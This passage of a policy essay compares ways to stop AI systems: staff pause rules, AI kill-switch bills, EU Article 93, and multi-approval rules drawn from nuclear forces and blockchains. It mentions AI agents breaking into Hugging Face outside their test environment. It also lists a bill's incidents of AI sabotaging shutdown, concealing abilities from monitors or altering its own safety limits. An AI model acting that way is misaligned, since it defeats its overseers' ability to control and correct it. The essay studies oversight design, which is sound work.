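| What staff know after 30 minutes | Stop only if someone shows danger | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The alert is real and the danger is clear | Stop | Pause or end the experiment |
| The alert is certainly false | Continue | Continue |
| They still can't tell | Continue | Pause |
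| Nobody has answered the page | Continue | Terminate, once the mechanism exists |

In the third row, the burden of proof has moved from the people who want to stop to the people who want to continue. A researcher who wants to save an experiment, often the person who knows it best, now has half an hour to find evidence that the alert is wrong. Under the ordinary practice, the researcher could save it by doing nothing. OpenAI's test is also whether the alert is false, not whether the activity seems tolerable. That leaves less room for the judgement that on-call staff made in June 2026, when they confirmed unusual activity by agents but advised that the run need not stop.

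A little arithmetic shows when such a strict test makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false stop and *L* the harm that a late stop would allow. Stopping is the better bet when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

If a false stop wastes $300,000 and a late one would do $5.7 million of harm, staff should stop whenever the chance of danger is above 5 percent. If "conclusively" means 99 percent certain that the alert is false, staff pause whenever the chance that it is real is above 1 percent. That threshold is right if a late stop costs 99 times as much as a false one. For an evaluation that costs $10,000 to repeat, that means about $1 million of harm, which a break-in at another company could plausibly cause. For a service that hospitals depend on, a false stop may be nearly as bad as the danger, and the same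 rule would be reckless.

The rule is also weak in places. OpenAI only "expects" a pause, three teams share the decision, and the published text did not specify what happens if they disagree. OpenAI said it would clarify who may pause or terminate an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Until it does, tired staff who face an unexplained alert during an expensive experiment can easily avoid a pause by deciding they are certain the alert is a false positive. Requiring them to write down the evidence for each false positive would make that harder, as would having someone from outside the three teams check a sample later.

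The 30 minutes are a compromise. They give staff time to avoid many false stops, but the activity may continue meanwhile. The engineer with the archive could not wait that long. She would need the rule reversed, with the pause first and the 30 minutes of investigation after it.

### Who takes the blame

Giving junior staff the authority to stop a system may only expose them to blame. After a false stop, customers complain, someone works out the cost, and the log records who ordered it. A late stop usually has many causes, so no one person has to feel responsible for it. An engineer who understands this will wait, even if she has the authority to stop the system.

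The formula above can also be applied to the engineer's own losses. If a false stop would hurt her career exactly as much as a late one, then *F* equals *L* for her, and she will stop only if the danger is more than 50 percent likely. The company in the example wants her to stop at 5 percent. A company that wants early stops therefore has to treat a false stop much more leniently than a late one.

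The usual reply is to promise that nobody will suffer for a stop made in good faith. A good model is the NRC's policy on emergency departures from a licence. In 1982 the NRC acknowledged that it might not agree afterwards with everything done at a plant, but said it would take enforcement action only if the departure was unreasonable in all the relevant circumstances of the emergency. An AI company could make the same promise to its engineers and judge each stop by what the engineer knew at the time. The reasonableness test matters because an engineer with complete immunity would have no personal reason to avoid false stops.

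*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes attaching a name to the decision to continue. Every consequential decision about an AI system would have a record, written before anyone acts on it, of who decided, who objected and whether anyone could still stop or undo the action. If someone senior overrode a warning, the record would show that person's name. An independent supervisor would hold the objector's name, so that a junior employee could say no without being punished. Reviewers would judge how the person reached the decision rather than how it turned out, since people judged on outcomes choose whatever is easiest to defend. The paper compares this to a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

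The paper also proposes that every agent have a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose and an expiry date. In the archive case, a register of these details could save the engineer some of the five minutes she spends finding out whether anyone ordered the deletions.

The authors, though, would give the main power to stop to a supervisor inside the company, not to the person on duty. The company would neither pay this supervisor nor be able to dismiss them. The supervisor could block a short list of actions: starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. This arrangement suits decisions that take days. For emergencies, the authors mention a short stop that only an independent body could extend, but they leave its rules for later. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions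 of this kind. The authors offer their precedents from other industries as illustrations, not as proof that the scheme would work.

Their most practical demand is that a company name the person who can stop a system and say whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. The company should also say whether its promise to protect that person has been tested. Workers on US offshore installations also have the authority to stop work, but accidents there have shown that they may still hesitate to use it. An engineer will more readily believe a promise of protection if she has seen a colleague keep their job and bonus after ordering a costly stop that proved unnecessary.

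## Let the government decide: the emergency-powers model

The engineer with the archive can stop her own company's agent but not another company's. She can do little if her employer restarts a dangerous system the next morning because customers are complaining. The people that system might harm may have no connection with the company, and under its rules nobody has to consult them, but a government can claim to decide on their behalf.

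### Why a company may wait too long

The threshold for stopping, *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*), depends on whose losses one counts. Suppose a false stop of a popular model would cost its developer $10 million in sales, while a late stop would let the model do $990 million of harm. A developer that counted all the harm would stop the model whenever the danger was more than 1 percent likely. But if most of the harm would fall on strangers, and the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of it, its threshold is about 9 percent. So when the chance of danger is between 1 and 9 percent, even a developer that isn't reckless keeps the model running.

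Courts could correct the calculation by making the developer pay for all the harm it causes. But as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a company can't pay out more than it owns, so any harm beyond that doesn't affect its decision. People who propose emergency powers often have in mind disasters that would cost more than the developer owns.

Competition gives companies another reason to wait. A company that stops alone may lose customers to rivals whose models have the same fault, even if all those rivals would accept a stop that applied to everyone. A market-wide trading halt solves this problem for share traders, but only a state can impose a similar halt on all AI companies. A state can also order a cloud provider to act when it would otherwise be afraid to break its contract with the developer.

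The democratic argument for this model is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. TJ Marlin, whose company sells AI security software, makes the related argument in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that when a company runs a system that acts in the world on its own, the public shouldn't have to take the company's word that it can switch the system off. Even a government's authority is limited, though, and Marlin concedes that no US order can reach people who run open or foreign models.

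All this is a good reason to let a government overrule a company that won't stop. But the government may judge badly, because officials also weigh their own losses. An official who feels only a tenth of the $10 million cost of a false stop has a threshold of about 0.1 percent, a tenth of what it should be. An official who fears blame for a hospital outage may wait as long as the company would. Some may not believe in the danger at all. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" that month and later in the month signed a voluntary safety accord with AI executives.

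### Who declares the emergency, and who ends it

Writers on emergency powers have mostly asked how a state can act fast without creating a power that outlasts the danger. The oldest answer comes from the Roman Republic. Two consuls shared the highest office and each could block the other, which could delay the response to an invasion. So the Senate could advise the consuls to name a dictator, and one of them would make the appointment. The dictator took command for a particular task, such as fighting a war, and had to leave office when it was finished or after six months at the latest. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus, as dictator, defeated an enemy army and resigned on the sixteenth day.

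John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), emphasise that in the Roman Republic the people who declared an emergency did not receive the emergency powers. A consul who named a dictator gave up command, so he had a reason not to exaggerate the danger. The dictator could not extend his own term. Hardly anyone could overrule him while he held office, so the time limit was an important check on his power. In 82 BC the general Sulla, whose army had just taken Rome, obtained the office without a time limit, and Julius Caesar later held it for life.

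John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), argued for trusting rulers with a standing power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". He reasoned that a legislature does not always sit, has too many members to act quickly and cannot foresee everything. His example is pulling down an innocent person's house to stop a fire spreading from the one next door. An official would be in much the same position if they shut down a model used by thousands of blameless customers because one copy of it was attacking a power company. Locke set no time limit on prerogative and appointed no one to judge its use. If a ruler abuses it, he wrote, the people can only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant resist.

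The German jurist Carl Schmitt drew a harsher conclusion from the same difficulty. His *Political Theology* (1922) begins: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that a constitution can list the powers available in an emergency, but it cannot describe every emergency beforehand. Whoever decides that an emergency exists and what to do about it is therefore the real ruler. On his account, no one reviews that person's decision, and the emergency ends when that person thinks normal life has returned. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and most people who cite him now do so as a warning. His point about definitions is still a problem for anyone who has to write a trigger. But the Roman arrangement shows that a state can manage fairly well without a definition, as long as it settles in advance who declares the emergency and when the power expires.

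Oren Gross, a legal scholar, worried that if judges stretch a law to permit drastic action in an emergency, the law stays stretched after the danger has passed. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he proposed leaving the law unchanged. An official who thinks it necessary to break the law would do so openly, explain what happened and wait for the public to judge. The legislature might then pass an act excusing the official, a jury might refuse to convict, or a court might impose the ordinary punishment. Because officials can't be sure of being forgiven, Gross expected them to break the law rarely.

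His model fits an AI shutdown poorly because it works best when officials can do the forbidden thing themselves. To shut down an AI system, they usually need the developer's engineers or a cloud provider's staff, and a company can refuse an order that has no legal basis.

Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, proposes emergency powers that become steadily harder for the executive to keep. The executive could act alone for a week or two, just long enough for the legislature to meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. In a chamber of 100 members, 21 could therefore end the emergency after about half a year. Ackerman also wanted the opposition to hold a majority on the committees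 that oversee the executive. The US National Emergencies Act does not require rising majorities, and presidents have renewed some emergencies for decades.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject most of these checks on the executive. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges and legislators know less than the executive and move more slowly, that emergencies make both problems worse, and that courts should therefore defer to the executive until the danger is over. They doubt that governments make worse mistakes in emergencies than at other times, and they rely on elections and public opinion to restrain leaders.

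The case for deferring to the executive in an emergency depends on the executive being the best informed. That is plausible for terrorism, since the government runs the intelligence services. In an AI incident, the developer owns the logs, and usually only its staff know how to read them. Deferring to whoever knows most would then mean deferring to the developer, which has a reason to wait. To justify deference on AI, a government would have to get the information quickly.

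Applied to an order to shut down an AI model, these doctrines would lead to quite different laws:

| Doctrine | Who declares the emergency | Who orders the shutdown | When the order ends | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | A body that won't hold the power itself | An official whom that body chooses for the task | When the task is done, or on a fixed date | Hardly anyone during the term |
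| Locke | The executive | The executive | When the executive thinks the danger has passed | No court, though the public may resist |
| Schmitt | Whoever really holds power | The same person | When that person chooses | Nobody |
| Gross | An official acting outside the law | The same official | No fixed date | The legislature, a jury or the voters, afterwards |
| Ackerman | The executive at first, then the legislature | The executive | When a vote to extend it fails | The legislature at each extension, with an opposition-led committee |
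| Posner and Vermeule | The executive | The executive | When the executive decides | Mainly the voters, since courts defer |

### Deliberating beforehand

Several of these arguments assume that only the executive has time to think in an emergency. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry disputes this in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), arguing that if people can foresee a danger, they have time to deliberate before it arrives. Her main example is cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). A bystander can start immediately because doctors have already spent years debating how hard to press, and the bystander learned the result in a class. Scarry also describes Switzerland's shelter network and the agreements among Canadian communities to help one another in disasters. Her larger concern is nuclear weapons, where governments have used the short warning time as a reason to keep legislatures and the public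 out of the decision.

Resuscitation suits her argument because cases of cardiac arrest are much alike, and Kaplow's point about rare and varied cases applies to her argument as well as to fixed rules. But who may give an order varies much less than the emergencies do. A state can settle that beforehand, along with how recipients will verify the order and how normal service will resume.

The US government did so for mobile phones after first doing it badly. When bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005, US authorities feared similar attacks in New York and cut mobile service in four road tunnels. They told neither the phone companies nor the public beforehand. NSTAC's *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, written by the committee that advises the president on telecommunications, describes the resulting disorder in both government and industry, at a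 time when people especially needed their phones. The committee formed a task force that August. On 9 March 2006 the government approved Standard Operating Procedure 303, or SOP 303, which works like this:

1. A state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser has designated, or the operations centre of the federal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides that a shutdown is needed. It may cover one tunnel or bridge, or a whole metropolitan area.
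2. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, a federal office that works with the phone companies. The centre confirms that the request is authentic and asks a series of questions to find out whether the shutdown is necessary.
3. The centre notifies the phone companies in the area, and they turn off the service.
4. Once nobody needs the shutdown any longer, the centre runs a similar process to restore service.

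The phone companies only have to confirm that the order is real, not judge whether there is a bomb. They can prepare for that because the order always comes from the same office. An AI company would need the same assurance. Marlin warned that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract people who wanted to steal it or fake an order. One office with a tested line to each developer and cloud provider would reduce that risk. A government could set up the office and its lines without waiting for a new emergency power, since they could also be used for warnings and requests.

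Step 2 also lets someone who didn't propose the shutdown question it. This is a little like the Roman separation, but much weaker, because NSTAC's account doesn't specify whether the centre may refuse. The account includes no deadline for any step, no date on which a shutdown lapses and no review afterwards.

Outsiders have found the procedure hard to check. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, asked for a copy after officials cut phone service in San Francisco subway stations during a peaceful protest in 2011, and sued when DHS would not release its criteria. A federal judge ruled for EPIC. The appeals court in Washington then sided with DHS, but said the department might still have to disclose some parts. DHS had argued that someone who learned the verification steps could impersonate an official. That is a fair reason to hide passwords and telephone numbers, but not the conditions under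 which the state may cut off a city's phones. A law on AI shutdowns could put the conditions and the verification details in separate documents from the start.

### What the AI measures would allow

Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, allows the European Commission to act against general-purpose models. It is the only power in this comparison that officials can already use. In the United States, the main texts are the *AI Kill Switch Act* and recommendations that California published in November 2026.

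| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain its system | The Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate |
| Official | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two others | "The state" | The European Commission |
| Permitted action | Anything proportionate, up to shutdown | Immediate shutdown | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model on the EU market |
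| Duration | No limit | None stated in the governor's summary | No fixed limit |
| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours, and to a federal court within 60 days | None stated in the governor's summary | To the EU's General Court within two months |
| Status | In committee in September 2026 | Awaiting legislation | Available since 2 August 2026 |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the U.S. House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. Under the sponsors' text, each of the following is a covered incident:

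- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- The system conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

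Only one of these conditions requires harm. An agent that quietly altered its own safety restrictions would meet the last condition even if it caused no harm. The trigger is therefore easy to meet, and the main limit on the Secretary is that any action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. For a minor incident, a proportionate action might be suspending one customer's account.

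However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The government could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define other structured testing. The bill also covers only companies that make the technology available to third parties, and OpenAI says the model behind the break-in was internal. The sponsors' text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may be why it fits the case badly.

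The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The power in the bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. Evidence of a credible risk matters only in another part of the bill, on the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to carry out.

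Timing is a bigger difficulty. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident, while a nuclear plant that departs from its licence in an emergency must report it within one hour. The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering anything. If the government first hears of an incident from the company's report, the order could come more than two weeks after the event. The bill is therefore of little use while an agent is destroying something, but it would be more useful against a company that has had days to stop a dangerous model and still refuses to.

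Once the order arrives, the company must save the model's weights and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Federal staff then verify this by audit or inspection, which is better than trusting the company's word. The warning may come too late to help customers much. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises businesses to keep a second model ready in case the government switches off the first. The same article mentions that in June 2026 the US government had already given Anthropic an order about two of its models on national security grounds.

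The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so the company might wait a week after the order for a first answer. The company may also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. The Secretary must report the order to Congress, which doesn't have to vote on it.

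A company that disobeys an order can be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That is at most $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than this from the model would give up more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The main threat to such a company is that the Attorney General can ask a court to intervene. The bill also forgives violations that result from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could repair it three weeks later and owe nothing. Such a failure is plausible, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September.

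#### Other bills in Congress

Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November 2026. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a briefing for companies' risk managers, the Act would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The briefing objects that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" comes with an explanation of what evidence would meet it. It doesn't mention which official would hold the federal power, a time limit or a way to appeal. Another bill, the updated FRONTIER Act, would set up an Office of AI Security and widen the duty to report incidents, with civil penalties for near misses.

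Some proposals concern the period before an emergency. On the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, six other House members proposed that independent auditors, accredited by the Department of Commerce, audit the security of the most powerful models. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes an earlier proposal by Senator Mark Warner that developers submit such models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. Neither proposal, as Reuters reports it, contains a shutdown order, but both could improve one, because officials who had already examined a model would need less time to understand what it was doing.

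None of these had become law by late November. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May that would have let the government turn off data centres and models, but the government refused it.

#### California

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law. One was a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable ones, which independent organisations would test continually. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar idea in 2024, as Kuang notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order itself doesn't authorise anyone to shut anything down, so it has no trigger, duration or appeal to compare.

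The agency consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office, and its recommendations came out on 18 November. The California governor's press release summarising them, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their own models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom says in the release that leaving regulation to the companies would be like letting a fox guard the henhouse.

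*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This leaves the first minutes to the company's staff, who have the logs and the controls. It is also easier for officials to establish that a company was asked to act and declined than to establish that a model is dangerous. The legislature would still have to decide how long a company may stay silent before that counts as a refusal. Without a deadline, a company could avoid the order for days by promising to investigate.

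Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Independent testing of the switches will probably take longer, because the executive order gives the state until 1 May 2027 just to publish how organisations can apply to become testers.

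#### Article 93

The European power looks more like product safety law than an emergency power. The Commission may ask a company to comply with its duties under the AI Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, the Commission may also ask the company to reduce that risk. Before the Commission makes any of these requests, its AI Office, which supervises such models, may open a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer binding commitments instead.

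A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. In urgent cases the Commission can impose the measure first and hear the company afterwards. A company that ignores the measure risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, that maximum exceeds a few weeks of the American fines. The measure stays in force during a challenge in the General Court unless the court suspends it.

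Withdrawing a model from the EU market leaves it running everywhere else. The withdrawal power also doesn't clearly cover a model that was never on the market, which is how OpenAI describes the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that outsiders don't know whether the Commission has used its powers, because the AI Office publishes nothing about their use. This is an early parallel to the secrecy that EPIC fought in the mobile phone case.

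#### The missing end date

None of these texts follows the Roman or the Ackerman model closely. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, the official who declares an incident also gives the order and hears the first appeal, and the order has no end date. Bureau of AI's complaint about vague triggers is reasonable, but better drafting can only partly fix the problem, for the reason Schmitt gave. A time limit is easier to write. If an order lapsed after 14 days unless Congress or an independent panel renewed it, a mistaken shutdown would interrupt service for two weeks rather than indefinitely, and people could tolerate a vaguer trigger.

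A time limit also carries a risk, because the company could put a dangerous model back into service if legislators were deadlocked on the fourteenth day. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the company to get the agreement of someone outside it before restarting the model, even after the Secretary's power expired on its fixed date.

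## Require several people to agree: restarts and releases

Requiring an outsider's agreement before a company restarts a model slows the restart, but it prevents any one person who is mistaken, threatened, bribed or malicious from restarting a dangerous system alone. The case for sharing authority is strongest when nobody can undo the step. If an employee wrongly publishes a model's weights, for example, colleagues cannot correct the mistake afterwards.

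### What extra approvals buy

Suppose three engineers judge separately whether a stopped system is safe to run. Each overlooks a real danger 20 percent of the time and sees danger in a harmless system 10 percent of the time. The company can require one, two or all three of them to approve.

| Approvals required | Chance that a dangerous system runs | Chance that a harmless system stays off |
|---|---|---|
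| One | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Two | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Suppose three engineers each have an 80 percent chance of noticing that a system is dangerous, independently of one another. If one approval is enough, the system stays off only when all three notice the danger, which happens 51.2 percent of the time (0.8³). If all three must approve, the system runs only when all three miss the danger, which happens 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). Requiring all three approvals also causes many more needless delays. It is a good rule if a delay means restarting on Tuesday instead of Monday, but a poor one if a hospital is waiting for the system.

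Requiring more approvals also protects against bad faith. If somebody bribes one of the three engineers to approve, that approval is enough under a rule that requires only one. If all three must approve, the bribe works only if both of the others overlook the danger, a 4 percent chance.

These figures assume that the engineers make their mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same faulty test report, they will probably be wrong together, and three approvals will give little more protection than one.

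### One person orders a nuclear launch, several carry it out

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the two-person rule in US nuclear forces. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two cleared people who know the task to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action by the other, so a guard who doesn't understand the work can't be the second person. In missile silos, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, two people must turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in time.

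The rule covers handling and launching nuclear weapons, but not the decision to use them, which the US president makes alone. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president doesn't need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and that neither can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds that almost every nuclear-armed state leaves the order to one leader.

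*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) follows a launch order from the president to the missiles. The president proves his identity with a code, and a command centre then needs about a minute to send an encrypted message to the launch crews. The crews compare codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. The message also contains the codes that unlock the missiles, so the crews can't launch on their own. Five crews of two officers control each group of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, even if the other six officers refuse. The missiles can leave two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can recall them.

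The Department of Defense wants a weapon always to work when the president orders its use and never to detonate otherwise. Needing only two crews out of five makes it more likely that the weapon will work when ordered, and having two officers in each crew guards against unauthorized use. The crews check that the order is genuine, but nobody has to agree that it is wise.

The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike is awkward for anyone who thinks irreversible steps should always need several approvals. Harry Truman originally reserved the decision for the president to restrain overeager generals. Today, supporters mainly argue that a president who learns of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to decide before the attack damages the means of responding, so waiting is irreversible too. Critics reply that US submarines would probably survive an attack, so a president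 could wait for better information and still respond.

Early in the Cold War, warning systems and communications were so poor that even the president's decision sometimes came too slowly. Presidents therefore authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, a practice called predelegation. In April 1956 Dwight Eisenhower let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach him.

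In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, John Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. Standing orders from 1957 to 1968 called for an automatic full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Lyndon Johnson revised them in 1968 on the unanimous recommendation of the advisers present. The last formal predelegation appears to have ended in 1992. General Robert Kehler, who once commanded US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better communications had also reduced the benefits.

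### Approvals that software counts

Blockchains use software to enforce the number of approvals, whereas nuclear silos use people and locks. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, whose operators are called validators. Its software can block a transfer of money until, say, four of six named people have signed with their digital keys, and no manager can waive the requirement.

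Thieves regularly exploit faults in programs that run on blockchains, so many projects have built in emergency halts. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) sort these halts by how much they stop and by who can order them (a few key holders, an appointed council, or the whole community by vote). Across 705 thefts and other exploits, the time taken to contain the damage varied systematically with who held the authority. Halts limited to particular accounts or functions contained the damage at least as well as halts of a whole service or network, and were slightly faster at the median.

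A theft on the Sui blockchain shows how different steps can need different numbers of approvals. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, a digital currency exchange on Sui.

| When | Action | Whose approval it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the start | Cetus closed its main trading pools | Cetus alone |
| Within hours | Validators refused the thief's transactions | Validators with more than a third of the stake |
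| 27 to 29 May | Validators voted to recover the frozen money | A majority of the stake voting, with more than half of all stake taking part |
| After the recovery | A trust account could pay the money back | Four of six key holders |

Stake is the currency that holders commit to validators, and it determines how much each validator's vote counts. A Sui transaction needs approval from validators with more than two thirds of the stake, so validators with just over a third can block it. The network's ordinary rules already make it easier to block a transaction than to approve one.

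By the time Cetus closed its pools, the attacker had taken the $223 million. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* reports that the validators began acting an hour and 20 minutes after the attack, though accounts of the exact time differ. They froze about $162 million, but the attacker had already moved roughly $60 million to another blockchain, where the validators could not freeze it.

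Recovering the frozen money was a bigger step, because it meant moving money without its holder's signature. Blockworks reports that Mysten Labs, a company that develops Sui, proposed a way to do this but withdrew it within hours after an outcry. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, then organised a vote of up to seven days and excluded its own stake. If neither side had a majority by the deadline, the software would not change and the money would stay frozen. Validators with 90.9 percent of the stake voted yes, and The Defiant reports that less than 1 percent opposed the plan.

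The approved change permitted only two transactions, one for each of the thief's accounts. Cetus, the foundation and the auditor OtterSec each received two of the six keys to the trust account, so no organisation could pay out the money alone. Cetus was to propose payments, and OtterSec was to check them against the published plan. The foundation was to sign only if another signer couldn't.

The freeze saved almost three quarters of the money, but the case was unusually easy to judge because hardly anyone disputed that the money had been stolen. Critics objected that validators could use the same power to freeze anyone's account.

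A second case shows why the scope of a power matters as much as the number of people who share it. On 18 April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from a service called KelpDAO. Some of the money reached Arbitrum, another blockchain, where nine of the 12 members of an elected Security Council must agree to an emergency action. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that the council froze $71 million. The freeze came shortly before midnight, New York time, on 20 April, about two days after the theft, according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*. The council left any release of the money to a wider vote, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026).

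Many replies on Arbitrum's forum were grateful, but several people pointed out that the same nine signatures could change the network's core software for any purpose, and asked the council to publish the conditions for using them. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) likewise warns against equating a narrow power to pause with an unrestricted power to change the software. An AI company could follow this advice by giving the engineer on duty a credential that can stop an agent but can't restart it, change its instructions or widen its access.

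### Who decides inside AI companies

AI companies have mostly described how they make release decisions in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will test models for severe risks and respond to those risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, created a Safety Advisory Group of staff to review the evidence on a model and make recommendations. The chief executive or a person they named made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

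That framework had a fast-track clause for severe risks that developed rapidly. Staff could ask the group to handle a report urgently, and its chair was to coordinate any immediate response with OpenAI's leaders. The clause set no deadline in minutes or hours and gave nobody on duty the power to act alone. Leaders could also decide without the group's approval.

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight set conditions for halting development. Publishing and following such a framework was voluntary until January 2026, when California began requiring it of large developers.

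The versions METR surveyed, in force at the start of 2026, differed in who made the decision. OpenAI's second version kept the advisory group, the chief executive's final decision and the board's power to reverse it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the most important judgements to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. Google DeepMind's framework sent plans for dealing with a dangerous capability to internal safety and compliance councils. These arrangements bring more people into a decision, but usually as advisers or reviewers, and a board's power to reverse a release is little help once somebody has published the weights.

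OpenAI has since added a mandatory alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before it lets more of its own staff use its Astra model (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A check at this stage is sensible because internal use can give a model tools and network access before any customer sees it. Lehane's post doesn't specify who decides whether a model has passed, or whether more than one person must agree.

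### One may stop, several must agree to start

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for treating stops and starts differently. Under it, even a junior member of the technical staff could halt the training of a model. The proposal is for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all mental tasks, but a company could adopt much of it.

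The worried employee would contact one designated person, who would carry out the pause. That person would have no dealings with the model while on this duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the employee would explain the pause to the project's compliance and risk teams, and extending it would need increasingly senior approval. A supermajority of an expert board would have to approve resuming training, letting staff use a new model, or giving a model further access to data, computers or other systems.

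The figures for the three engineers show why this can work. Letting any one of them stop a system has the same effect as requiring all three to approve a restart, because under either rule the system runs only while nobody objects. A dangerous system is then very unlikely to run, but there will be many false stops. That is acceptable if the false stops are short and do little harm, as is usually the case with an hour's pause in a training run.

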